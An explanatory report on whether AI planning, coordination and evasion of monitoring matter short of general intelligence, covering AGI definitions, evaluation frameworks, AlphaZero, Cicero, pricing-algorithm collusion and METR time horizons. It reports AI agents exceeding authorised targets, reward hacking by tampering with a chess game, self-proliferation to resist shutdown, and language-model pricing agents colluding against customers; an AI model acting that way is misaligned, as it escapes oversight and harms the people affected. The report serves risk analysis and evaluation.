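# Whether AI planning and coordination abilities warrant concern short of general intelligence

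## What the claim is and what would count against it

Some researchers think three abilities matter for decisions about releasing and using an AI system even if it is not generally intelligent: carrying out plans of many steps, coordinating copies of itself, and evading monitoring. Much of the public argument about the dangers of AI is about when or whether anybody will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical form of AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. These researchers think that is the wrong thing to watch for. People can accept their claim without believing that AGI is near. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, will themselves become AGI. He still told an audience in December 2025 that "you can't really align them", meaning get them to behave as their makers intend,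 according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025).

### Agents, copies and monitoring

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and gives it a task that takes many actions. Suppose a company asks an agent to find out why its website has slowed down. The agent reads the server's records, changes a setting, measures the speed again and, if nothing has improved, tries something else. This is multi-step planning, in which later steps depend on earlier ones and the sequence changes when a step fails.

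Because a model is software, the company can also run forty copies of it at once, each with its own task and record. The copies coordinate when they adjust their actions to one another, for instance by dividing up the server's files so that no two examine the same one. They may do this by exchanging messages or by reacting to each other's changes. Some philosophers take coordination seriously partly because models are easy to copy. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, use the word "supernumerosity" for the possibility that a population of capable systems grows quickly and, if its members cooperate, gains considerable power through numbers alone. Whether the members would cooperate is far from certain, and settling the question requires evidence about coordination.

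Monitoring means that people or software check what a system does, while it works or afterwards. For example, an engineer might read the agent's commands each evening, or a program might raise an alarm whenever the agent opens the customer database. An agent evades monitoring when it takes a route that avoids the checks. Harm can also go unnoticed because nobody set up a check where it occurred, and the two cases are easy to confuse afterwards.

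### Why AGI has no agreed definition

In 2018 OpenAI defined AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) object that such a definition reduces scientific and social questions to an economic measure. They also argue that the spread of the term creates an "illusion of consensus". They count eight notions of generality in machine learning alone, including the variety of tasks a system performs, how well it handles material that wasn't in its training data, and the range of goals it can pursue. A system could be general in one of these senses but not in the others.

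OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, also said that month that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. It found no generally accepted test, only many proposals. These range from Alan Turing's imitation game to a list of ten very different tasks by Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who would take success on eight as strong evidence of generality.

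Astra's most striking result was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments in which a system must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, gives a score of 62.7% with the standard test set-up and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Even so, it said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. A month later Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, still expected AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

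Part of the trouble is that people use "AGI" for two measurements, the breadth of a system's abilities and their level, which Musser separates in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Because the word covers both, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google can say that AGI came with the language models of several years ago, and Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI before companies took up the term, can reply that a truly intelligent system would not need to consume the whole internet first. The psychologist Alison Gopnik rejects the premise they share, saying in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural."

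Contracts still depend on the term "AGI". Some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology last until OpenAI reaches AGI, and since October 2025 an expert panel has to verify any announcement that it has, as Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* explains. A regulator who planned to tighten the rules "when AGI arrives" would need a similar panel, and the panel would need a definition. This is a reason to watch particular abilities instead, provided that people can measure them better than they can measure AGI.

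### The argument in steps

Laid out in order, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Whether an AI system causes harm depends on particular abilities, on its access to tools and systems, and on how well people oversee it.
2. A system can have those abilities without having general ability.
3. Some existing systems have them.
4. So decisions about releasing and using a system should turn on those abilities, and not on whether AGI has arrived.

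The conclusion depends partly on the practical assumption that a developer can detect the abilities before release, and well enough to act on the results.

The opening premise combines ability, propensity and access, which a human case helps to separate. A bookkeeper at a small firm has the ability to disguise a payment in the accounts. Her propensity is what she tends to do in given conditions, including whether she would disguise a payment. Her access depends on whether she holds the password to the firm's bank account. The firm loses money only if she has the ability, propensity and access to steal and the auditor misses the payment. Its owner can hire someone honest, keep the password to himself or pay for a better audit. He cannot sensibly hire a bookkeeper who knows nothing about accounts, since the job requires the same knowledge that would let her steal. He also learns little about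 how she would behave with a password from her clean record at a job where she never had one.

Ability and propensity are also separate in AI systems, and measurements of the two can move in opposite directions. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and OpenAI afterwards built a test modelled on that incident. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards OpenAI applies in its products, did so 48% of the time, compared with 0% for the newer and more capable GPT-6 Astra. However, this result covers only one set of conditions, and anyone who finds conditions in which Astra behaves differently could still use its abilities.

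Some writers put the relation between ability and oversight in symbols. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define a gap

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

where the first term stands for what AI systems can do that has serious consequences at time t, and the second for the combined capacity of developers, governments and institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt them. If the first grows faster than the second, the gap widens. No one has a scale for either quantity, as they say themselves, so the formula calculates nothing. It does show why generality can drop out of the premise. A limited system running at large scale, or connected to important decisions, can outrun the people in charge of it without surpassing them across the board.

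### How the idea developed

For decades the standard story of AI risk was the "intelligence explosion", the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 suggestion that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Sceptics who found this far-fetched tended to dismiss AI risk along with it. Krakovna (2015), in *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, argued that the danger would remain even if such an explosion were impossible. One reason she gave is that a general AI with internet access could break into thousands of computers and copy itself onto them, making it hard to shut down. Many researchers would be tempted not to isolate such a system because doing so would be inconvenient. Her argument still assumes general AI, and her main example from a narrow program is harmless. A search procedure set to design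 an oscillator on a circuit board produced a makeshift radio that picked up a signal from nearby computers.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) defines the systems of concern by three properties instead of by general intelligence. The first is advanced capability, which means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. The second is agentic planning, which means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, based on a model of the world, as a person does when planning and taking a trip from New York to San Francisco. The third is strategic awareness, which means having a model of the world broad enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. A system with strategic awareness could predict, at least as well as a person, what would happen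 if it resisted being switched off, and would use that prediction in its plans.

A system can have some of these properties without the others. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, plans by Carlsmith's standard but lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request does not count as a planner if it never uses the plan to pursue anything. Carlsmith said explicitly that AGI was not a requirement. He listed the rival meanings of "human-level AI" in a footnote and remarked that some people use "AGI" to mean little more than "the big AI thing".

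His bar was still very high, since beating the best humans at hacking or strategy takes far more ability than completing a useful sequence of steps. The harm he had in mind was the permanent disempowerment of humanity. He first put its probability by 2070 at about 5%, then raised it to more than 10% in a May 2022 note. He also doubted that any single threshold of ability could be both necessary and sufficient for the danger.

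In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) turned the list into something to test for. They separated evaluations of dangerous capabilities, which test what a model can do, from evaluations of alignment, which assess how prone it is to use its capabilities to do harm. Their table has nine dangerous capabilities. One is long-horizon planning, in which the model adapts its plans to unexpected obstacles or adversaries and can plan in new settings without much trial and error. Getting past monitoring appears under "self-proliferation", a model's ability to spread beyond its developers' control. Shevlane and colleagues list collusion with other AI systems among the behaviours that alignment evaluations should look for, which makes coordination a matter of propensity more than ability.

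"Model evaluation for extreme risks" (2023) proposes that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if it would be capable of causing extreme harm when misused or misaligned. Bad evaluation results could delay a training run, or restrict or stop a release. Monitoring would continue after release, because no one can anticipate everything a model will do in use. The paper defines extreme harm as roughly tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable social and political disruption. That threshold is below human extinction but far above most AI incidents since then.

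The idea reached a wider readership in November 2025 through *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous*, an article by Shakeel Hashim in Transformer, a publication that covers the politics of AI. Hashim argued that a model with strong biological skills, or one that can run damaging cyberattacks at scale, could cause disaster while remaining mediocre at everything else. He thought many people had come to treat catastrophic risk as something that begins at a distant, undefined threshold, and had stopped listening. But he thought some risks, "such as loss of control", do rely on AGI.

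That exception matters a great deal here, because a loss of control would probably involve planning, coordination and evasion of monitoring. Hashim's main examples are of people using AI as a tool. If he is right about the exception, his article supports concern about narrow expertise in dangerous subjects much more than concern about those three abilities.

### How much ability a catastrophe needs

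*Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a forum post from about early 2025, sets a different threshold. It argues that existential risk from AI agents will not arise before agents match people strategically. It says the agents to watch for are "strategically superhuman", meaning better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action. This includes predicting people and institutions, persuading and building coalitions, and planning and acquiring resources over years. Such agents need not be better at everything, since an agent that cannot solve a Rubik's cube with its own hands can pay someone who can. The post therefore agrees with Carlsmith that existential risk does not require AGI, but disagrees with anyone who expects it from planning ability alone.

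Commenters questioned the definition. One pointed out that people with AI tools would become better strategists too, so the standard would keep moving and AI might never pass it. Another imagined a small agent on a laptop, with little money and no safeguards, and saw no reason to think that humanity had lost. The writer replied that strategic ability, as the post uses the term, depends on the situation, so an agent without resources does not have it. This answers the laptop case, but it treats access as part of ability, while the bookkeeper's case keeps the two separate. It also means that no test of a model by itself could show whether the model is strategically superhuman.

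According to Bales and colleagues, the case for AI catastrophe depends on high capability at tasks useful for gaining power, not on any unified notion of general intelligence. They report that Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon disagree, holding that AI would threaten humanity only if it had a richer general intelligence that included the ability to reflect on its own goals. Müller and Cannon also hold that such a system would seek ethical coherence and might not keep a harmful goal. Bales and colleagues reply that people have often threatened large parts of humanity without reflecting on their goals in this way.

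These disputes concern the worst outcomes. A company deciding whether to release an agent must also consider stolen data, damaged systems and fraud. The claim about the three abilities can be true for these lesser harms even if the forum post is right about extinction. People who argue about "danger" without saying how severe a harm they mean will often misunderstand each other.

### Four replies, and the word "narrow"

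Some critics think the abilities are overstated. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that benchmarks make AI seem more capable than it is and that long-horizon planning remained unsolved (Fortune, 2025). Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, published in Transformer's *Capabilities + Risks* section in January 2026, criticized the best-known chart of AI's growing ability to carry out long tasks.

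Others attribute the incidents to human and engineering failures, such as overly broad permissions, weak isolation and logs that nobody read. They think the remedy is ordinary security work, and that focusing on the agent's abilities excuses the people responsible.

The writers who call AI a "normal technology" hold that its effects will depend far more on how companies, laws and institutions respond than on what any model can do. Even they accept that things "would not be normal at all" if strong AGI came into use within a decade, according to Transformer's *Silicon Valley should put the mask back on*.

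The last group accepts that limited systems can do damage but denies that they could cause a catastrophe. Its members say a system would need general ability to cause one, or at least strategic ability beyond that of the best human organisations.

The claim's wording is a separate difficulty. "Narrow" describes a chess engine or a pricing program well, but it poorly describes the agents behind most of the recent alarm, which run on general-purpose models. In Transformer, Hashim described Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, as "a general-purpose AI agent". Shevlane and colleagues were also writing about general-purpose models throughout. If breadth and level are separate measurements, as Musser says, these agents already have much of the breadth and differ from AGI mainly in level and reliability. "Short of AGI" is then a position on a scale, and nobody knows how near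 the top today's agents are. If Agüera y Arcas is right, they have already reached AGI, which would undercut their use as examples of danger without generality. The practical advice would still stand, because a threshold that models crossed several years ago cannot help anyone decide which of the latest ones to release.

### What would weaken each step

Incident records would count against the premise that harm depends on particular abilities, access and oversight if they showed that systems with similar abilities, permissions and supervision caused very different amounts of harm, and that a broad measure of general competence predicted the difference. The premise would be incomplete if the largest harms turned out to be what Shevlane and colleagues call structural risks, which depend especially on how AI interacts with social, political and economic forces. They left these risks out of their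 scope because testing a model reveals little about them.

The best recent evidence that planning and coordination abilities can be separated from general intelligence is the uneven record of one model, GPT-5.5. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, it completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported. The same model scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May 2026. It could carry out a long sequence of skilled actions without much skill at learning unfamiliar games. Four months later Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the set-up, so the separation, if it was one, closed quickly. The 37-point difference between set-ups also suggests that a low score on such a test may partly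 reflect the conditions rather than a missing ability. If planning and general skill keep rising together like this, they will remain separable in principle, but the distinction will stop mattering because no developer will have a model with one and without the other for long.

Whether existing systems have these abilities is a question of fact, and each ability needs its own evidence. Planning has the most. The evidence includes the simulated attack and a campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which state-backed Chinese hackers used Claude Code against companies and governments. According to Transformer, AI carried out 80 to 90% of the work and four intrusions succeeded. The premise would be weaker if humans had made the difficult decisions in such cases, or if agents that succeed against a simulated network fail against a defended one. Marcus warns in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival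 have been greatly exaggerated* that people confuse high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world, and this warning applies to planning scores as much as to claims of AGI. Evidence of planning also does not show that copies of a model coordinate well, or that they can evade monitoring outside a test built for the purpose.

The conclusion could fail even if every premise is true. It would be bad advice if tests before release regularly missed abilities that users found within weeks, or if they raised so many false alarms that developers learned to ignore them. It would be nearly useless if withholding one model made no difference because an equivalent was already on sale. And it would need replacing if researchers agreed on a test for AGI that predicted harm better than any list of abilities.

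## Narrow programs that plan or coordinate in board games and price-setting

Game programs and pricing software offer a clean test of whether planning or coordination is worrying in itself, because they can be very narrow. A chess program only plays chess, and a pricing program may only set the price of petrol. With agents built on general-purpose models, it is hard to tell how much of the trouble comes from a particular ability and how much from their breadth.

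### How AlphaZero looks ahead

AlphaZero, a successor to DeepMind's AlphaGo, plays chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it learned each game starting from random play, knowing only the rules.

A neural network takes a board position as input and produces two outputs. One is a probability for each possible move, which serves as an initial estimate of how promising the move is. The other is a number predicting the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

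The program then checks the network's initial assessment with a tree search, which simulates many possible continuations. At each branch it favours moves that the network rates highly, moves that have led to good positions, and moves it has not yet examined much. Suppose the network gives a quiet pawn move a probability of 60% and a queen sacrifice 2%. Most early simulations follow the pawn move, but a few try the sacrifice. If the positions after the sacrifice keep scoring well, later simulations try it more often. AlphaZero chooses its move according to how often the search visited each one, so it may well sacrifice the queen.

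In training, AlphaZero plays both sides, and the outcome flows back into the network. After each game the training procedure adjusts the network to reduce this quantity:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term trains the network to judge positions by how games end, since z is the actual result and v is the result the network predicted. In the second term, π is the share of the search spent on each move, and p is the probability the network gave each move before searching. Reducing this term trains the network to immediately propose moves it previously found only by searching. The last term keeps the network's parameters, θ, from growing too large. The improved network makes the next search better, which produces better training data.

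After four hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion. The fully trained version won 28 and drew 72 of 100 games against Stockfish. It examined about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, so its strength came from choosing good lines to explore.

AlphaZero, like AlphaGo, is a planner without strategic awareness by Carlsmith's standard. Its training method is general enough to have worked for three games, but each finished program is narrow because DeepMind trained a separate one for each game.

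### Cicero and the use of promises

Diplomacy, unlike chess, involves negotiation. Seven players compete for territories called supply centres. On every turn they talk in private pairs before all moving at once, and they are free to break any promises they make. In 2022 Meta's Cicero became the first AI agent to play the game at human level, as Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*.

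AlphaZero's method would not have been enough. A program that learns to cooperate only by playing against itself may settle on conventions that no human ally shares. An earlier program that was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy did badly at a table with several people. Cicero's planner therefore assumed that each player i tries to maximise

U_i = u_i(π_i, π_−i) − λ D(π_i ‖ τ_i)

The first term is the player's expected payoff from strategy π_i, given what everyone else does. The second is a penalty for departing from τ_i, the way a person would probably play after the conversation so far. If λ is large, the planner predicts that people will behave much as they usually do, and if it is small, it predicts that they will do whatever serves them best. An ally's message changes the prediction by changing τ_i, but a promise has less effect if the ally would gain by breaking it.

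Cicero used these predictions to choose its own moves and the moves it wanted from the other player, a pair of plans that Bakhtin and colleagues call an "intent". A language model further trained on human Diplomacy games then turned the intent into a message. For example, if Cicero planned to enter Bulgaria with an ally's help, the message might ask for support there. Filters discarded messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the intent or gave too much away. Cicero revised the intent every time it sent or received a message. Expert players judged 93% of its unfiltered messages consistent with its intent, compared with 76% for a language model that saw neither the intent nor the board.

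Cicero entered 40 games in an anonymous online league between August and October 2022 and sent 5,277 messages. It averaged a score of 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents, and finished in the top tenth of participants who had played more than one game. The players did not know that one of them was a program. None wrote during a game that they suspected it, though one voiced a suspicion about one of Cicero's accounts afterwards.

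### Why the games stayed harmless

Cicero could plan, persuade and coordinate with people who believed it was human, but it could act only within a game of Diplomacy. A player who trusted it risked nothing worse than losing a supply centre, though its abilities look alarming when listed without that context. AlphaZero could do even less, since it could only make legal moves.

Cicero's developers raised ethical concerns, including the possible misuse of dialogue systems that pursue goals and the question of when to tell players they are facing an AI. The first is about what others might build with the method. The second was a real issue for the 82 opponents, but it came from the researchers' decision to keep the program anonymous and would have arisen with a weaker program too. Cicero also could not plan lasting manipulation, because it considered how its messages would affect the current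 turn's moves but not how they might affect a relationship over a whole game.

In 2025, Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies risky behaviour in AI systems, had language-model agents play chess with access to the computer running the game. The agents sometimes altered the game instead of playing it. This is reward hacking, which means getting a good score in a way the designers did not intend.

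AlphaZero is far better at planning in chess than the language-model agents, but it could not have tampered with the game even with the same access, because tampering is not among the moves it can consider. The agents had the access and also knew something about computers, and the experiments cannot show how much each contributed. They do show why planning skill alone is not enough for concern, because it is a poor guide to danger until one knows which actions the system can include in its plans.

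### Two programs that learn not to undercut each other

A pricing program can only set prices, so its actions are as limited as a chess program's, but real customers pay those prices. The concern is collusion, in which competing firms keep prices high instead of undercutting one another.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated a market in which two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to supply. In each period, both firms simultaneously choose a price from the same 15 options. At the competitive price, about 1.47, neither firm could earn more in a single period by changing its price alone. The monopoly price, about 1.93, is what one owner of both firms would charge. Both figures come from *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023), which uses the same set-up.

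A separate program sets each firm's price by Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. The program keeps a table with a row for each of the 225 combinations of prices the two firms could have charged in the last period, and a column for each of the 15 prices it could charge now. Each of the 3,375 cells holds an estimate of the total future profit from charging that price in that situation. After every period the program updates the one cell it has just used:

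new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit just earned + δ × best value in the next row)

α, set at 0.15 in the main experiment, is the weight given to new experience, and δ, set at 0.95, is the weight given to future profits. Suppose a cell holds 6.00, the firm has just earned 0.32, and the best value in the row it has now reached is 6.20. The new value is 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.32 + 0.95 × 6.20), or about 6.03. The price did slightly better than expected, so the program is a little more likely to choose it next time. The program chooses prices at random at first and relies more on the table over time. It has no instructions to cooperate, exchanges no messages with its rival, and starts with no information about the market.

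Calvano and colleagues measured the result by the profit gain:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A value of 0 means that the firms earn what they would under competition, and a value of 1 means that they do as well as a monopoly. Over 1,000 sessions of the main experiment, the average was 0.849. With the baseline values, the demand formula in the paper gives each firm a profit of about 0.223 per period at the competitive price and 0.337 at the monopoly price. A profit gain of 0.849 therefore corresponds to an average profit of about 0.320:

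Δ = (0.320 − 0.223) / (0.337 − 0.223) = 0.097 / 0.114 ≈ 0.85

The programs captured about 85% of the extra profit a monopolist could have made. By the same formula, the share of customers who buy neither product rises from about 6% at competitive prices to about 27% at monopoly prices.

High prices alone would not prove collusion, because a program that had learned badly might overcharge by mistake. Economists usually reserve the word "collusion" for prices that firms keep high by rewarding cooperation and punishing price cuts. Calvano and colleagues tested for this by forcing one program to cut its price for a single period, then letting both programs return to their learned behavior. For a pair that had settled at 1.78, the demand formula implies that a cut to 1.58 raises the cutter's profit by about 10% in that period. In the next period the rival dropped its own price to about 1.54, and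 prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. Counting the price war, the cutter ended up about 3% worse off than if it had left its price alone. Such cuts were unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

The programs also priced competitively when they had no means of colluding. Programs with no memory of past prices could not punish a rival, and they made only modest gains. When the researchers reduced the weight the programs gave future profits from 0.95 to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%. Rounding the competitive price up to the nearest allowed price would alone produce a gain of about 12%. Adding competitors weakened the collusion but did not end it. The profit gain was 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

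The price-setting programs are much simpler than AlphaZero. They don't simulate what might happen next or model their rival. Each looks up its price in a table, using the rival's last price to help select the row. Even so, they learned to coordinate at their customers' expense, which shows that harmful coordination requires neither general intelligence nor looking ahead.

### The objection that this is too slow and artificial

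These pricing programs learn very slowly. In the middle of the range of settings that Calvano and colleagues tried, a pair needed 850,000 periods on average to settle. If each period lasted five minutes, that would take about eight years, and the firms would charge random prices for much of that time. Few companies would tolerate this, and a competitor could exploit them while the programs were learning.

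The programs also learn strategies that are specific to one partner. When the researchers paired trained programs with new rivals, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%. Cicero's developers had met a similar problem with self-play, which can produce habits that unfamiliar players don't share. Real markets have further disturbances. When another firm entered and left at random, the gain fell below 60%, and punishments became so mild that undercutting was often profitable.

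Results also depend on the type of program. In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026), which uses the same market with a finer set of prices, the Q-learning rule reached collusive prices, but a small language model trained by a different learning method did not. The deep-learning programs in *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* settled at a price only 38% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

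Calvano and colleagues called their experiment a proof of concept and left open how quickly such programs could learn to cooperate. They noted that profits began to rise long before the programs' strategies had settled, and that firms could train their software in a simulation before using it. Programs paired with new rivals learned to cooperate again in less than a tenth of the original time. In financial markets, where trading is much faster, millions of interactions could happen within days.

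Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) replied more directly in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* by replacing the tables with language models. Each GPT-4 agent was instructed in everyday language to maximise its firm's long-run profit. In every period it saw the prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, along with notes it had written to itself, and then set a price. The instructions did not mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was a machine. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

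The agents reached prices above the competitive level within 300 periods. Differences in the wording of their instructions that a manager would probably not notice affected how high prices went. One version repeated that profit was the main goal, while another added that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Both led to high prices, but the first produced higher ones, with profits close to the monopoly level. Fish and colleagues found that concern about price wars was part of the reason for the high prices. When they replaced an agent's notes at early points in the runs with a sentence about avoiding price wars and reran the simulation from there, the agents set substantially higher prices. The main result held with GPT-5.2, a much later model, and when the competing firms used different pricing agents. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), where firms choose quantities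 of several goods instead of prices, language-model agents divided the market between them.

This answers the complaint about speed but weakens the argument about narrow systems, because a language model can price sensibly from the start only after learning from an enormous amount of text. The Q-learning experiments show that narrow systems can collude, and the language model experiments show that collusion can happen quickly, but neither shows a narrow system colluding quickly. Both also take place in simulated markets. Evidence from real markets is increasingly needed because firms are already handing over pricing decisions. According to Fish and colleagues, several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted generative AI tools for pricing.

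### German petrol stations

The best evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where petrol stations must disclose their prices and pricing software became widely available in 2017. No public record shows which stations bought the software, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for sudden changes in how stations behaved. Two members of the team, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain the method in an article also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The researchers tracked how often a station changed its price each day, how quickly it reacted to competitors, and how it responded to oil prices and to the weather. They counted a station as having adopted the software if at least two of these four measures shifted sharply within four weeks. About a fifth of stations met the test, and most of the shifts came in mid-2017.

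Stations that buy pricing software may differ from those that do not, so simply comparing the two groups could mislead. The researchers instead used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software to predict whether a particular station would. They reasoned that a brand's headquarters may help its stations pay for new technology regardless of local conditions.

Adoption raised margins, the difference between price and cost, by about 15%. A station with no competitor nearby gained nothing. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40% compared with markets where none had. This pattern suggests that the software did more than help stations read demand, because otherwise a station with no competitors should have benefited too, as should a single adopter among three. Stations in markets where everybody had adopted also became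 more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

Even so, Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software company or petrol brand in the study. The researchers also could not see which software each station used. Separate programs might have learned to avoid undercutting one another, as in the simulations, or competing stations might have bought the same software from one supplier, which would require no learned coordination.

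### Rents and the RealPage litigation

RealPage, a Texas company, supplies landlords with software that recommends rents. In American lawsuits, tenants allege that landlords gave this shared software private information about rents and vacancies and used its recommendations to push rents above competitive levels. The landlords who settled with the tenants deny wrongdoing.

On 15 October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee gave final approval to settlements worth $359.9 million with 41 landlords and property managers, according to IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025*. Tenants' shares are based on estimated overcharges of 2% to 13%, depending on the local market. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, quotes a legal expert who called the approval "not the final word necessarily". Claims continue against RealPage and the landlords who have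 not settled, and no court has ruled on whether the allegations are true. That month the parties were also discussing a possible further settlement. Beck (2026) reports in *Judge Rejects Updated AG Bid To Join RealPage Deal Talks* that the judge refused to let state attorneys general join the talks but said he would consider their objections.

Governments have also brought cases. In May 2026 a federal judge in North Carolina approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage (Dixon 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The company admitted no wrongdoing but must stop using confidential information to help landlords set rents (WSOC-TV, *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*). North Carolina was still pursuing its own case at that point. In September the District of Columbia reached settlements worth $9.3 million with two more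 landlords (Monterose 2026, *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*).

The losses alleged in this case are large for tenants but far below what Shevlane and colleagues counted as extreme harm. The case is also weak evidence about what software can do by itself, because the accusation is that people shared information through it. The Justice Department's remedy addresses that sharing, so it would not stop the Q-learning programs, whose only input was the prices both firms had charged. Clark and Ershov note that in most countries a firm that independently adopts such a program breaks no competition law, because a violation requires communication between competitors.

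Calvano and colleagues suggest that courts and competition authorities could test pricing software directly. An investigator would put a suspect program in a simulated copy of its market, cut a rival's price, and see whether the program starts a price war and then returns to the old price. Investigators can't test a human manager this way, and the test is much easier to run on a program that can only set prices than on an agent that can use a whole computer.

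## METR's time horizon and how long a task an AI can carry through

The best-known measure of agents that can use a whole computer comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR proposed rating a model by the length of the tasks it can finish, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do them. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

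### Timing people, then running the model

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the suite it used in the first half of 2026 has over a hundred tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained and has a result that a program can check.

METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do each task as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, which gives one very slow worker less weight than an ordinary average would. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. METR uses experts' estimates for some tasks because it has no reliable times for them.

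METR then gives the model tools and runs it six times on every task, up to a limit on time and on the amount of text it may process. Software and human reviewers look through the runs for reward hacking, which METR calls cheating, and correct the scores. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which estimates the chance of success at any task length. The curve has this form:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

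Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the formula gives one half), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If a model has a horizon of four hours and β is 1, its chance on a one-hour task is 1/(1 + 1/4), or 80%, and its chance on a 16-hour task is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If β were 0.7, the 50% horizon would still be four hours, but the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time would drop from an hour to about 33 minutes. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a good deal in how far people should rely on them.

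The time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, though it is often mistaken for the time an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. At five times human speed, an agent would finish 27 hours of human work in about five and a half, so an engineer who reads its commands once a day might not see any of them until the job was over.

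METR also doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that can't be understood without remembering the earlier ones. That makes the time horizon a reasonable measure of multi-step planning, at least for work on computers.

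### From one hour to 27

In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour, and METR estimated that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours. A forecaster who had just predicted a likely horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026 then wrote a second post, titled *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

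*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports METR's latest results. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

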